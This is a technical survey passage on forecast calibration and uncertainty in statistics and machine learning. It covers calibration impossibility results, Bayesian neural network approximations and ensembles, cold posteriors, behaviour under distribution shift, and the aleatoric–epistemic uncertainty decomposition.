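Dawid wondered whether some prior could avoid the problem by incorporating its own calibration record, but thought this "doubtful, although not impossible". Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior can do this.

In the proof, the real chance of rain depends on the forecast. When the forecast is x, the chance is x + ½ if x is at most ½, and 1 − x otherwise. It then rains on 80% of the days given a 30% forecast and on 30% of the days given a 70% forecast. The chance of rain never equals x, so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every forecast they keep using. The proof works for any prior, because the forecasts can be calculated from the prior and the chance of rain set accordingly.

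Dawid and Mark Schervish both replied. I̶n̶ Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes the replies and takes the argument further.

Dawid's version involves no chance. It rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so low forecasts are always followed by rain and high forecasts never are. For any fixed forecasting rule, there is a definite sequence of wet and dry days on which it fails, so the problem doesn't depend on the weather reacting to forecasts.

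Schervish showed that every forecasting system is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which no computable system is calibrated. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid answered that any computable Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to this second set of sequences, so in that sense they are rare.

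Belot argues that in another sense, taken from topology, failures of calibration are typical and successes are rare. A property of sequences is typical in this sense if one player can always force it in a game where two players take turns writing finite stretches of the sequence. A player who wants to spoil the forecasts can keep writing on each turn until the average error on either the low-forecast or the high-forecast days is at least a quarter. The other player can't prevent this, however long their own stretches are.

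How worrying Belot's result is depends on whether topological typicality is a good guide to what we should expect. For a fair coin, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated with probability one, yet the sequences on which this forecaster is calibrated are topologically rare. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a particular forecaster to fail. It does count against the view that rationality requires forecasters to be certain they will succeed, which was Belot's main target.

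### Calibrated forecasts without a model of the world

A forecaster can avoid the failure in Oakes's construction by randomising the forecasts. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The opponent can prevent calibration if the forecaster can't randomise, but a forecaster who can randomise can bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

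This depends on what Nature sees. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. The calibration error can then shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T days. If Nature could see the drawn forecast before choosing the weather, randomising would not help.

In a later survey, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof:

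1. Allow only the forecasts 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and make the forecaster's loss the average squared gap between forecast and frequency.
2. Suppose Nature had to announce its strategy first, including any use of chance. The forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and round it to the nearest allowed forecast. Over enough days, the expected loss would be at most 1/k.
3. The minimax theorem of game theory states that in a game like this, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the order of announcement makes no difference if both sides can randomise. Some randomised strategy therefore keeps the expected loss to 1/k even when the forecaster goes first.

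The forecaster in step 3 needs no meteorology. Calibration therefore can't show that a forecaster understands the weather.

More demanding tests have the same flaw. Alvaro Sandroni considered any test that gives a verdict after a finite number of days and would probably pass a forecaster who knew the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra explain that, for every such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the true probabilities can use a randomised strategy that will probably pass.

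These results assume a forecaster that is trying to pass the calibration test. Someone who trains a model on photographs and then checks its calibration on new ones still learns something, but they would learn much less from checking a forecaster that could adjust every prediction to its past record.

### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

A forecaster's expectations can also differ from the facts in interval estimates. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, whereas a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is.

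Credible intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior. If the parameter were drawn from the prior and the data were then drawn from the model, a 95% credible interval would contain the parameter 95% of the time. For a particular parameter value, the coverage can be higher or lower.

Suppose the prior for an unknown quantity is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement has a normal error with standard deviation 1. After one measurement x, the 95% credible interval is x/2 ± 1.39. The prior moves the center of the interval halfway from x to zero, so the interval is more likely to contain the true value when that value is near zero than when it is far away.

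| True value | Coverage with 1 measurement | Coverage with 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 94.1% |

The middle column averages 95% when weighted by the prior, because the prior makes values as far out as 3 very unlikely. That average does not guarantee 95% when the true value is 3.

With 100 measurements the prior hardly matters, and the credible interval nearly coincides with the usual confidence interval. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives general conditions for this. Roughly, the model must be correct and smooth, the number of parameters must stay fixed as the data grow, and the prior must not exclude the area around the true value. The clinic that ruled out 60% violates the last condition, and its intervals never contain the true rate. The theorem also doesn't cover a neural network with more parameters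 than training examples.

With little data, a prior that pulls estimates more strongly towards 50% makes them biased but also prevents confident mistakes. Grefsrud and colleagues consider a class probability estimated from a single positive case. A flat prior gives the next case a 2/3 probability of being positive, while a prior with almost no weight gives it nearly 100%. Draper argues in *Coherence and calibration* that vague priors sometimes help calibration and sometimes don't, depending on how the past data relate to what is being predicted.

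### Checking the computation with simulated data

Because Bayesian intervals must be right on average over the prior, statisticians can use this fact to find mistakes in their software. Talts and colleagues described the method in 2018 under the name simulation-based calibration:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Run the software on the simulated data to get, say, nine draws from the posterior.
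4. Record the rank of the original value among the nine draws, from lowest to highest.
5. Repeat many times.

*Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the documentation for the Bayesian modeling program Stan, explains why the ranks should be uniform. Given the simulated data, the original value is itself a draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions. In 1,000 repetitions, each rank should come up about 100 times. The software's posteriors are too narrow if the original value lands at the two ends too often, and too wide if it lands in the middle too often.

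The test never uses real data, so it can't detect a bad model. The clinic's software would pass, because every simulated rate would lie between 20% and 40%. Passing also doesn't prove that the computation is right, because software that ignored the data and returned draws from the prior would produce uniform ranks too, much as Model C was calibrated without distinguishing one lesion from another.

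### Calibration from minimising a proper loss

Most neural networks are trained to lower a loss, usually the log score, without a prior or a posterior. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that such training need not produce calibrated probabilities, and finds the condition under which it does. Many people have assumed that it would, because the log score is a proper scoring rule.

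Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half the cases are negative, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The curve with the best log score gives about 81% at x = 1, where the true probability jumps from 50% to 100%. Logistic regression could also have produced a flat line at 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a worse log score.

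Relabelling a model means changing its output probabilities by a fixed rule, such as replacing every 60% with 30%. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling improves its expected score under a strictly proper scoring rule. Models A and C meet this condition, but Model B does not, because relabelling turns it into Model A, which scores better. A calibrated model may still be improved by using information other than its outputs.

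Neural networks can't carry out every relabelling, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for gradual ones, in which the size of the adjustment changes no faster than the output does. For the Brier score,

(smooth calibration error)² ≤ largest possible improvement ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

The smooth calibration error is a variant of ECE that changes only slightly when predictions change slightly. If no gradual remapping of the predicted probabilities could improve the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

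A deep network could carry out a gradual relabelling with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one has probably already made any improvement of this kind. Logistic regression has no extra layers to use. This part of the argument is informal, but it fits the history of image models. The condition applies to the loss on new data, while training lowers the loss on the training data. The networks of 2017 fitted small data sets almost perfectly, so their training loss fell well below their loss on new data. With very large data sets, the two losses stay close. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the explanation to language models that have only learned to predict text, though it presents the mechanism as a conjecture.

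Bayesian reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for calibration, because a network can be calibrated without a prior, and a coherent forecaster with the wrong prior can stay miscalibrated indefinitely.

### Whether calibration can justify degrees of belief

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1983 that calibration could explain why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. He required that a person's degrees of belief be able to match the frequencies in some possible course of events. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain fails this requirement, because no set of days could be 60% wet and 60% dry.

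This is a reason to be coherent, but not a reason to prefer one coherent person over another. Kadane's odd-and-even forecaster is also coherent, since it could rain on exactly the odd-numbered days.

Teddy Seidenfeld objected in 1985 to giving calibration so much importance. He argued that in the long run it can't help anyone choose between coherent opinions, because every coherent forecaster with feedback is sure of being calibrated. In the short run, it rewards dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on nine days, four of them wet, and now believes that tomorrow has a 90% chance of rain. If they say 90%, their expected ECE over the ten days is 0.068. If they say 50%, it is 0.010, because rain would bring the record to five wet days in ten. A forecaster who cares only about ECE should therefore say 50% despite believing 90%, which means that ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

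Later philosophers mostly moved from calibration to accuracy. James Joyce argued in 1998 that for any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth whatever happens. Scores like Brier's measure this closeness and don't reward a forecaster for saying 50%.

Dawid thought that a coherent forecaster with a bad record should treat their own probabilities as they would a statistical system, and revise or replace them when they clearly conflict with the facts, even though this is incoherent. He admitted that nothing guarantees the revised forecasts will be better. Kadane replied that no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. A forecaster who had really specified Π would also have decided in advance how to respond to every possible record, so they would have no reason to change their mind. But he also thought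 that no human could specify Π in full, which weakens his reply as practical advice.

The dispute matters less for machine learning, as Dawid noticed. Users of a diagnostic system don't have to believe it is infallible, so they can recalibrate or discard it without contradicting themselves.

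## Approximate Bayesian methods and ensembles for neural networks

A Bayesian neural network predicts with its posterior predictive, an average over all possible settings of the weights. Write w for the full set of weights, D for the training data, x for a new photograph and y for its label. The average is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

where p(y | x, w) is the softmax output of a network with weights w, and p(w | D) is the posterior density of those weights.

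Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network, because the output depends on the weights in too complicated a way to allow a formula like the one for the clinic's malignancy rate. Trying every combination of ten values per weight would take 10¹⁰⁰ calculations for a network with only 100 weights. A computer can multiply prior by likelihood for any one setting of the weights, but turning that product into the posterior density requires dividing by another integral over all the weights.

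Most methods therefore replace the integral with an average over a limited number of settings, w₁ to w_S:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

The methods differ in how they choose the settings. Ordinary training is the case S = 1. If the loss is the log score plus a penalty on large weights that corresponds to a normal prior centred on zero, training searches for a peak of the posterior, and predictions use only that point.

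### Methods for choosing the weights

The Laplace approximation, which MacKay applied to neural networks in 1992, treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the trained weights. The more steeply the loss rises around those weights, the narrower the distribution. For the clinic that has seen ten lesions, one of them malignant, the posterior peaks at 16.7% and the curvature there gives a standard deviation of 10.8 percentage points. The approximation therefore predicts a 16.7% chance that the next lesion is malignant, while the exact answer is 21%. It also puts about 6% of its probability on malignancy rates below zero, which are impossible. Network weights can be negative, so they don't have this second problem, but a network's posterior is also lopsided and has many peaks, and the approximation describes only one of them. For a network with a million weights, the curvature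 matrix has a trillion entries, so users usually keep only part of it or apply the approximation only to the last layer.

Variational inference also settles for a simple distribution, q, but fits it during training. Usually q gives each weight its own independent normal distribution, and training adjusts the means and widths to maximise

(average log-likelihood of the data under q) − (divergence of q from the prior).

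The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and the q at the maximum is the one closest to the posterior by that measure. The independence assumption tends to make q too narrow. Suppose two weights each have a posterior standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The best independent q gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.44. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, q gives that sum a standard deviation of 0.62 instead of 1.95.

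Monte Carlo dropout is much easier to apply. Many networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random share of their units at every training step, and users normally turn it off before making predictions. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, run the network many times on the same input and average the outputs. They gave the procedure a Bayesian interpretation as a form of variational inference. However, much of the spread in the outputs comes from the chosen dropout rate. If a unit drops out 10% of the time, with the usual rescaling, a weight of 3 on its output has an effective standard deviation of 1, whether the network learned that weight from a hundred photographs or a million.

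Sampling methods try to draw weights from the posterior itself. The most accurate in common use is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC):

1. Start from some setting of the weights and give it a random push.
2. Treat the loss as a landscape and simulate a ball sliding over it, in many small steps. Each step needs the slope of the loss on the entire training set.
3. Move to the end point or stay put, with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulation.
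4. Record the weights and repeat.

In the long run, HMC visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. No test can prove that a run has gone on long enough, because most of the posterior may lie in a region that the ball hasn't reached. Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo estimates the slope from a small batch of data, adds noise and leaves out step 3, so each step takes far less computation. Without the correction in step 3, it can sample from the wrong distribution unless the steps are very small.

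A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. The user averages their softmax outputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that they found five networks much better than one and that more than ten added little. Because the copies share a design and a training set, they can make the same mistake, and their agreement is then misleading.

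*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared the computational requirements of variational inference, dropout and ensembles. The table adds the other methods, where k is the number of settings averaged.

| Method | Training | Network runs per prediction | Storage, relative to one network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, simplest form | One ordinary run, plus the curvature | k | 2 |
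| Variational inference | One run, often hard to tune | k | 2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One ordinary run | k | 1 |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo | One long run | k | k |
| HMC | Up to hundreds of thousands of times an ordinary run | k | k |
| Deep ensemble | k ordinary runs | k | k |

### Ensembles under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these methods on shifted data. They trained networks on images, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online adverts, then tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They corrupted the test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in 16 ways at five strengths each. The table gives the median ECE over these 80 combinations and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the combinations exceeded.

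| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method got worse as the shift increased, but the ensembles got worse most slowly. ECE alone is a poor guide. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the median ECE of a single network but a slightly worse median Brier score, so its better calibration came with less ability to separate the classes.

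Variational inference was the best method under shift on the MNIST handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues couldn't get it to work well on larger problems. On the adverts, variational inference had an expected calibration error of 25%, compared with about 10% for a single network. Versions that apply dropout or variational inference only to the last layer need less computation, but they did worse than an ordinary network on the shifted images. Ensembles also had plenty of room for improvement. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed 10 familiar classes with 60 unfamiliar ones, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

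These results favour averaging over different networks, but they provide little evidence for or against Bayesian inference. Variational inference, the method with the most explicit Bayesian derivation, was the least dependable, and Ovadia and colleagues classed deep ensembles as non-Bayesian. One possible reply was that variational inference is a crude approximation and that a more accurate one would do better.

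### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, tested that reply with stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on film reviews, and varied a temperature T in

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T).

This temperature acts on the distribution of the weights, whereas temperature scaling acts on a network's raw scores. T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A lower value gives a "cold" posterior, which is narrower, as though every observation had occurred 1/T times. If the clinic with ten lesions used T = 0.1, the standard deviation of its posterior would fall from 10.6 to 3.4 percentage points without any new data.

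Wenzel and colleagues found that cold posteriors (T < 1) improved predictions, although from a Bayesian point of view lowering the temperature is unjustified and should make them worse. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 gave better accuracy and a better log score than T = 1, and cold posteriors also improved the Brier score and ECE. The ordinary posterior (T = 1) did worse than a single network with standard training. Several earlier papers had already used cold posteriors, at least two of them by accident.

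Wenzel and colleagues first checked whether sampling error, the simplest explanation, caused the effect. They built small problems with data generated from the prior and the model, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. The faster sampler agreed closely with HMC on these problems, and both did best at T = 1. The team then examined the prior. A typical network with weights drawn from it gave high probability to the same few classes for every photograph, which is an implausible assumption. But changing the width of the prior didn't remove the effect.

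If Wenzel and colleagues were right, better inference would only bring a network closer to a posterior that predicts badly, which is again the problem of misspecification. Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov claimed in 2020 that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a slightly different model, which would make it legitimate, but Wenzel and colleagues say this argument is wrong.

### Sampling the posterior at great cost

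Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, removed most of the doubt about inference by running HMC on networks of a practical design, using 512 of Google's specialised chips. For CIFAR-10, each new setting of the weights took 70,248 steps, and each step required a pass through all 40,960 training images. They ran three chains of 290 settings and discarded the first 50 of each. The whole experiment took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, whereas Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary network with 200. Izmailov and colleagues intended the experiment as a reference for judging methods that need less computation, not as a practical method.

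Their results contradicted the cold-posterior finding. At T = 1, HMC had better accuracy and a better log score than an ensemble of 50 networks on both the photographs and the film reviews. They then reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues and found that the effect disappeared when they turned off data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. Augmented images carry extra information, but the likelihood still counts each photograph only once, so the posterior may be wider than it should be, and cooling it may be a reasonable correction.

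This explanation doesn't obviously apply to the film-review task, where Wenzel and colleagues found the effect in a model whose likelihood they described as clean. Izmailov and colleagues found no benefit from cooling on the same task, but they used a different sampler and a narrower prior.

The table shows how the methods performed on ordinary and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The last column is the share of ordinary images on which each method chose the same class as HMC.

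| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between chains) |
| Stochastic-gradient Monte Carlo, basic form | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

The results on ordinary images support using more accurate inference. On corrupted images, however, HMC was no more accurate than a single network and much less accurate than the approximations that take less compute. Among the stochastic-gradient samplers, the versions that matched HMC most closely were less robust to corruption than the basic one. Cooling the posterior made HMC more robust to corruption, although Izmailov and colleagues had found it unnecessary on familiar data.

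*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, a 2021 follow-up, offers an explanation. If a pixel is black in every training image, the data provide no information about the weights attached to it. HMC draws those weights at random from the prior, whereas ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them towards zero. The random weights have no effect while the pixel is black, but they add noise to the prediction when a corrupted image makes it bright. HMC represents the missing information correctly given its prior, but the prior allows for effects that real images don't have.

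Better inference didn't clearly improve calibration either. On CIFAR-10, HMC was underconfident, and the two best-calibrated methods were deep ensembles and variational inference, even though variational inference was the least faithful approximation apart from the single network. HMC's accuracy was also unremarkable by ordinary standards. A similar network that Wenzel and colleagues trained in the usual way, with augmentation and all 50,000 images, reached 92.2%.

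### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles should not be contrasted with Bayesian methods, because a method should be judged by how well it approximates the posterior predictive. Variational inference usually samples around one peak of the posterior, where the networks may all make similar predictions. An ensemble has fewer members, but they come from different peaks and their predictions differ more, so their average may be closer to the posterior predictive.

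The main objection is that nothing ensures an ensemble's members are distributed according to the posterior. Suppose that 90% of the posterior probability lies in a region where the networks give a lesion a 10% chance of being malignant, and the rest lies in a region where they give it a 50% chance. The posterior predictive probability is 14%. If training is equally likely to end in either region, a large ensemble will give about 30%, and adding members won't correct the error. The members also lie near peaks of the posterior density, whereas in high dimensions most of the posterior probability usually lies away from those peaks.

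The HMC results favour Wilson and Izmailov on the practical question. Ensembles' predictions agreed with HMC's as often as those of the basic stochastic-gradient sampler did, and more often than those of variational inference, although both of these methods are generally considered Bayesian. But the ensembles' predictions were more confident than HMC's, and their average isn't guaranteed to approach the posterior predictive as the ensemble grows. It seems fair to call a deep ensemble a non-Bayesian procedure that gives a decent approximation to a Bayesian prediction. Being Bayesian isn't enough to recommend a method, since HMC did poorly on corrupted images.

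### Ensembles and larger single networks

Training and running an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute as a single network of the same size, and that compute could instead go to a larger network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether anything would be lost by using the larger network. Most people thought so, because a single network gives only one prediction and therefore lacks the disagreement that an ensemble's members can show on an unfamiliar image.

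Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = disagreement between members + average uncertainty of the members

For two classes, one measure of the uncertainty of a probability p is 2p(1 − p). If five networks give a lesion a 10% probability of being malignant and five give it 50%, the average probability is 30%, with an uncertainty of 0.42. The networks' individual uncertainties average 0.34, and the remaining 0.08 comes from their disagreement.

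In one study, researchers trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks, and compared their predictions on familiar and shifted images. As expected, the networks within an ensemble disagreed more on the shifted images. But among images with the same average uncertainty across the networks, disagreement was almost identical for both kinds. Disagreement rose under shift only because the individual networks had become less certain, so it added hardly any information about the shift beyond their average uncertainty.

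They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier score, and their largest improvements over a single small network were on largely the same images. Across many designs, ensembles and single networks that performed equally well on familiar data also performed about equally well on shifted data. All the shifted images came from classes the networks had learned, so the experiments don't show how much an ensemble's members disagree about an object from a new class.

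Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. The two results may be compatible, because doubling the filters gives a network roughly four times as many weights, while the ensemble in that study had ten times as many. Abe and colleagues also claim only that a single network can match an ensemble if it is large enough and well chosen. Finding that network takes work, while training five copies of an existing one takes almost no work and can be done in parallel.

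### Averaging can make forecasts underconfident

Averaging models' predicted probabilities usually improves the Brier score, but it can worsen calibration. Suppose a specialist clinic sees 1,000 lesions, half of them malignant, and has two calibrated models, one using the photograph and the other using the patient's history. Each predicts a probability of malignancy of either 80% or 20%, and their errors are independent among malignant lesions and among benign ones.

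| First model | Second model | Lesions | Malignant | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 340 | 320 (94%) | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 160 | 80 (50%) | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 160 | 80 (50%) | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 340 | 20 (6%) | 20% |

When both models give an 80% probability of malignancy, the lesion is malignant 94% of the time, because two separate pieces of evidence support the same diagnosis. The average of their predictions is still 80%, so it is underconfident, with an ECE of 9.6%. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated and underconfident.

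When an ensemble averages its networks' predictions, its confidence (the top probability) can't exceed the average confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If the members are overconfident, as the image networks of 2017 were, averaging therefore brings confidence and accuracy closer together. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that HMC benefits in the same way. For some images, their sampled networks alternated between giving the correct class almost 100% and almost 0%, but the average of such extreme forecasts can still be well calibrated.

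Averaging makes calibration worse if the members are already calibrated or underconfident. When combining an ensemble with temperature scaling, it is therefore better to average first and then fit T to the result, because scaling each network separately calibrates the members and makes their average underconfident. The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident would also need a correction after averaging.

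### Far from the training data

Many people want uncertainty estimates mainly to warn them about unfamiliar inputs, and the six-method comparison by Grefsrud and colleagues is discouraging on this point. Four of the methods used neural networks: a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble whose training loss encourages disagreement, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs a distribution over the class probabilities. The other two were classical Bayesian models: a Gaussian process, which treats nearby points as similar, and a mixture model, which estimates where the data lie.

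Each data point had two coordinates, and nearly all the training points lay within a distance of about 30 from the centre. The test points lay at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, where a sensible method would give each class a probability of about 50% and report high uncertainty. The neural methods mostly gave one class nearly 100%, with uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process gave about 50% with high uncertainty. The mixture model also reported high uncertainty, but its probabilities drifted away from 50% as the training set grew.

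The failure comes from the networks' ReLU activation function, which makes their raw scores change linearly once the input is far enough from the data. Suppose two members of an ensemble have scores for one class, relative to the other, that grow by 0.05 and 0.1 per unit of distance. At a distance of 20, they give the class probabilities of 73% and 88%. At 1,000, their scores are 50 and 100, and softmax turns both into probabilities within 10⁻²¹ of 1, so the difference between their slopes no longer shows in their probabilities.

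Replacing ReLU with a function that levels off sometimes helped, but not consistently across data sets and sample sizes. Grefsrud and colleagues also made a data set in which the two classes were statistically identical, so the correct probability of each class was 50% everywhere. Evidential learning could predict this probability, but its estimated uncertainty was still almost zero far from the data. With enough data, the Gaussian process's uncertainty also fell to nearly zero everywhere.

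The researchers warn against generalising from a few artificial data sets, and they didn't test HMC, variational inference or the Laplace approximation. Photographs also differ from points on a plane because pixel brightness has a maximum, so an input can't move away from the data indefinitely. Still, this was an easy problem with a known answer, so a method that fails on it needs separate evidence before anyone relies on it to flag unfamiliar inputs.

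### The case for Bayesian deep learning and the problem of scale

Papamarkou and colleagues defend the Bayesian approach in a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They argue that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy on large collections of images and text. In their view, Bayesian methods have more to offer where a system must choose which data to collect next, keep learning as data arrive, or work with scientific measurements. They accept that the methods face serious difficulties and suggest combining them with large pretrained models.

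Some of the HMC results support Papamarkou and colleagues. On five small regression problems, with a network of 50 hidden units, HMC mostly equalled or beat the alternatives, often by a wide margin in log score. Data are scarce in such problems, so many settings of the weights remain plausible, and the network is small enough to sample properly. Most of the evidence against Bayesian methods comes from image classifiers with tens of thousands of training examples, and those experiments don't test the uses they have in mind. But their case is mostly about what Bayesian methods could do, and the results under shift show that even very careful inference can fail at a task that people often cite as a reason for using it.

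Large language models require much more computation and memory for these methods. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Laplace matrix would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and a deep ensemble of ten would require ten complete training runs. Researchers often adapt a language model to a task by freezing its original weights and training a much smaller set of extra ones, called a low-rank adapter. To reduce the computation and memory needed, some have applied Bayesian methods only to the adapter. In 2023, Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to these adapters and reported better calibration. In 2025, Samplawski and colleagues used variational inference in a still smaller space inside the adapter, which let them work with larger models.

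These methods represent uncertainty only about the adapter. Every version of the model in the average shares the same frozen weights, so if the original training introduced an error that the adapter doesn't correct, all the versions are likely to repeat it with the same confidence.

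## Separating noise in the data from gaps in the model's knowledge

Suppose a network gives two lesions a 50% chance of being malignant. One is a common type, and half of the similar lesions in the clinic's records were malignant. The other is unlike anything in the training data. The doubt about the common lesion is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or noise in the data. The doubt about the unfamiliar lesion is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

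People separate the two to find out whether more data will help. Labelling more photographs might settle the unfamiliar case, but the prediction for the common one would stay at 50%. Without the distinction, a system meant to flag unfamiliar inputs will also flag familiar photographs that are ambiguous.

The boundary depends on the model's inputs. If the clinic starts recording patients' ages, some of what looked random from the photographs alone becomes predictable. "Aleatoric" therefore means only that more data *of the same kind* wouldn't reduce the uncertainty.

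The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are old in the study of probability, but they became popular in machine learning after Kendall and Gal used them in a 2017 paper on computer vision. They defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the model's parameters, which enough data would remove. They also claimed that only epistemic uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data.

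For numerical predictions, the usual calculation splits the total variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose one network predicts a house price of £300,000 and another predicts £340,000, each with a standard deviation of £20,000. Working in thousands of pounds, the average of their variances is 400, which counts as aleatoric. The variance between their predictions is also 400, which counts as epistemic. The total is 800, which gives a standard deviation of about £28,000.

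### The entropy decomposition

For classification, the standard formula splits an ensemble's uncertainty as Abe and colleagues did, but measures it with entropy:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The members can be the networks in an ensemble or weight settings drawn from a posterior. Researchers usually call the left-hand side total uncertainty, the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when one class is certain, to 1 bit, when each class has a 50% chance.

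| Two members' probabilities of malignancy | Total | Average entropy ("aleatoric") | Mutual information ("epistemic") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 10% and 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

Mutual information is how much the biopsy result is expected to reveal about which member is right. If the members give 0% and 100%, a single biopsy shows which one is right. If they give 10% and 90%, a malignant result makes the second member nine times as likely to be right as the first, and the uncertainty about which is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47, a reduction of 0.53 bits.

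### Ignorance and disagreement

The algebra is correct, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that its terms don't measure what their names suggest. Suppose a clinic has no data on its malignancy rate and gives every rate from 0 to 100% equal weight. By the formula, 0.72 bits of its uncertainty are aleatoric and only 0.28 are epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 bit only if the clinic is sure that either all its lesions are malignant or none are, and thinks both equally likely. Such a clinic knows a great deal, because it has ruled out every rate in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

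Mutual information does measure how much the clinic should expect more data to help, given its prior, even though it doesn't measure how little the clinic knows. If the true rate is 50%, more data won't make the next lesion any easier to predict. If it is 10%, the entropy of the prediction will eventually fall from 1 bit to 0.47. The average fall, over all the rates the clinic considers possible, is 0.28 bits.

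Wimmer and colleagues also think that epistemic uncertainty should stay the same when the members' probabilities shift but remain equally far apart. Mutual information instead rises from 0.029 bits for members at 40% and 60% to 0.047 bits for members at 10% and 30%. This seems a weaker objection, since going from 10% to 30% triples the estimated risk and there is no obvious reason to treat the two gaps as equal.

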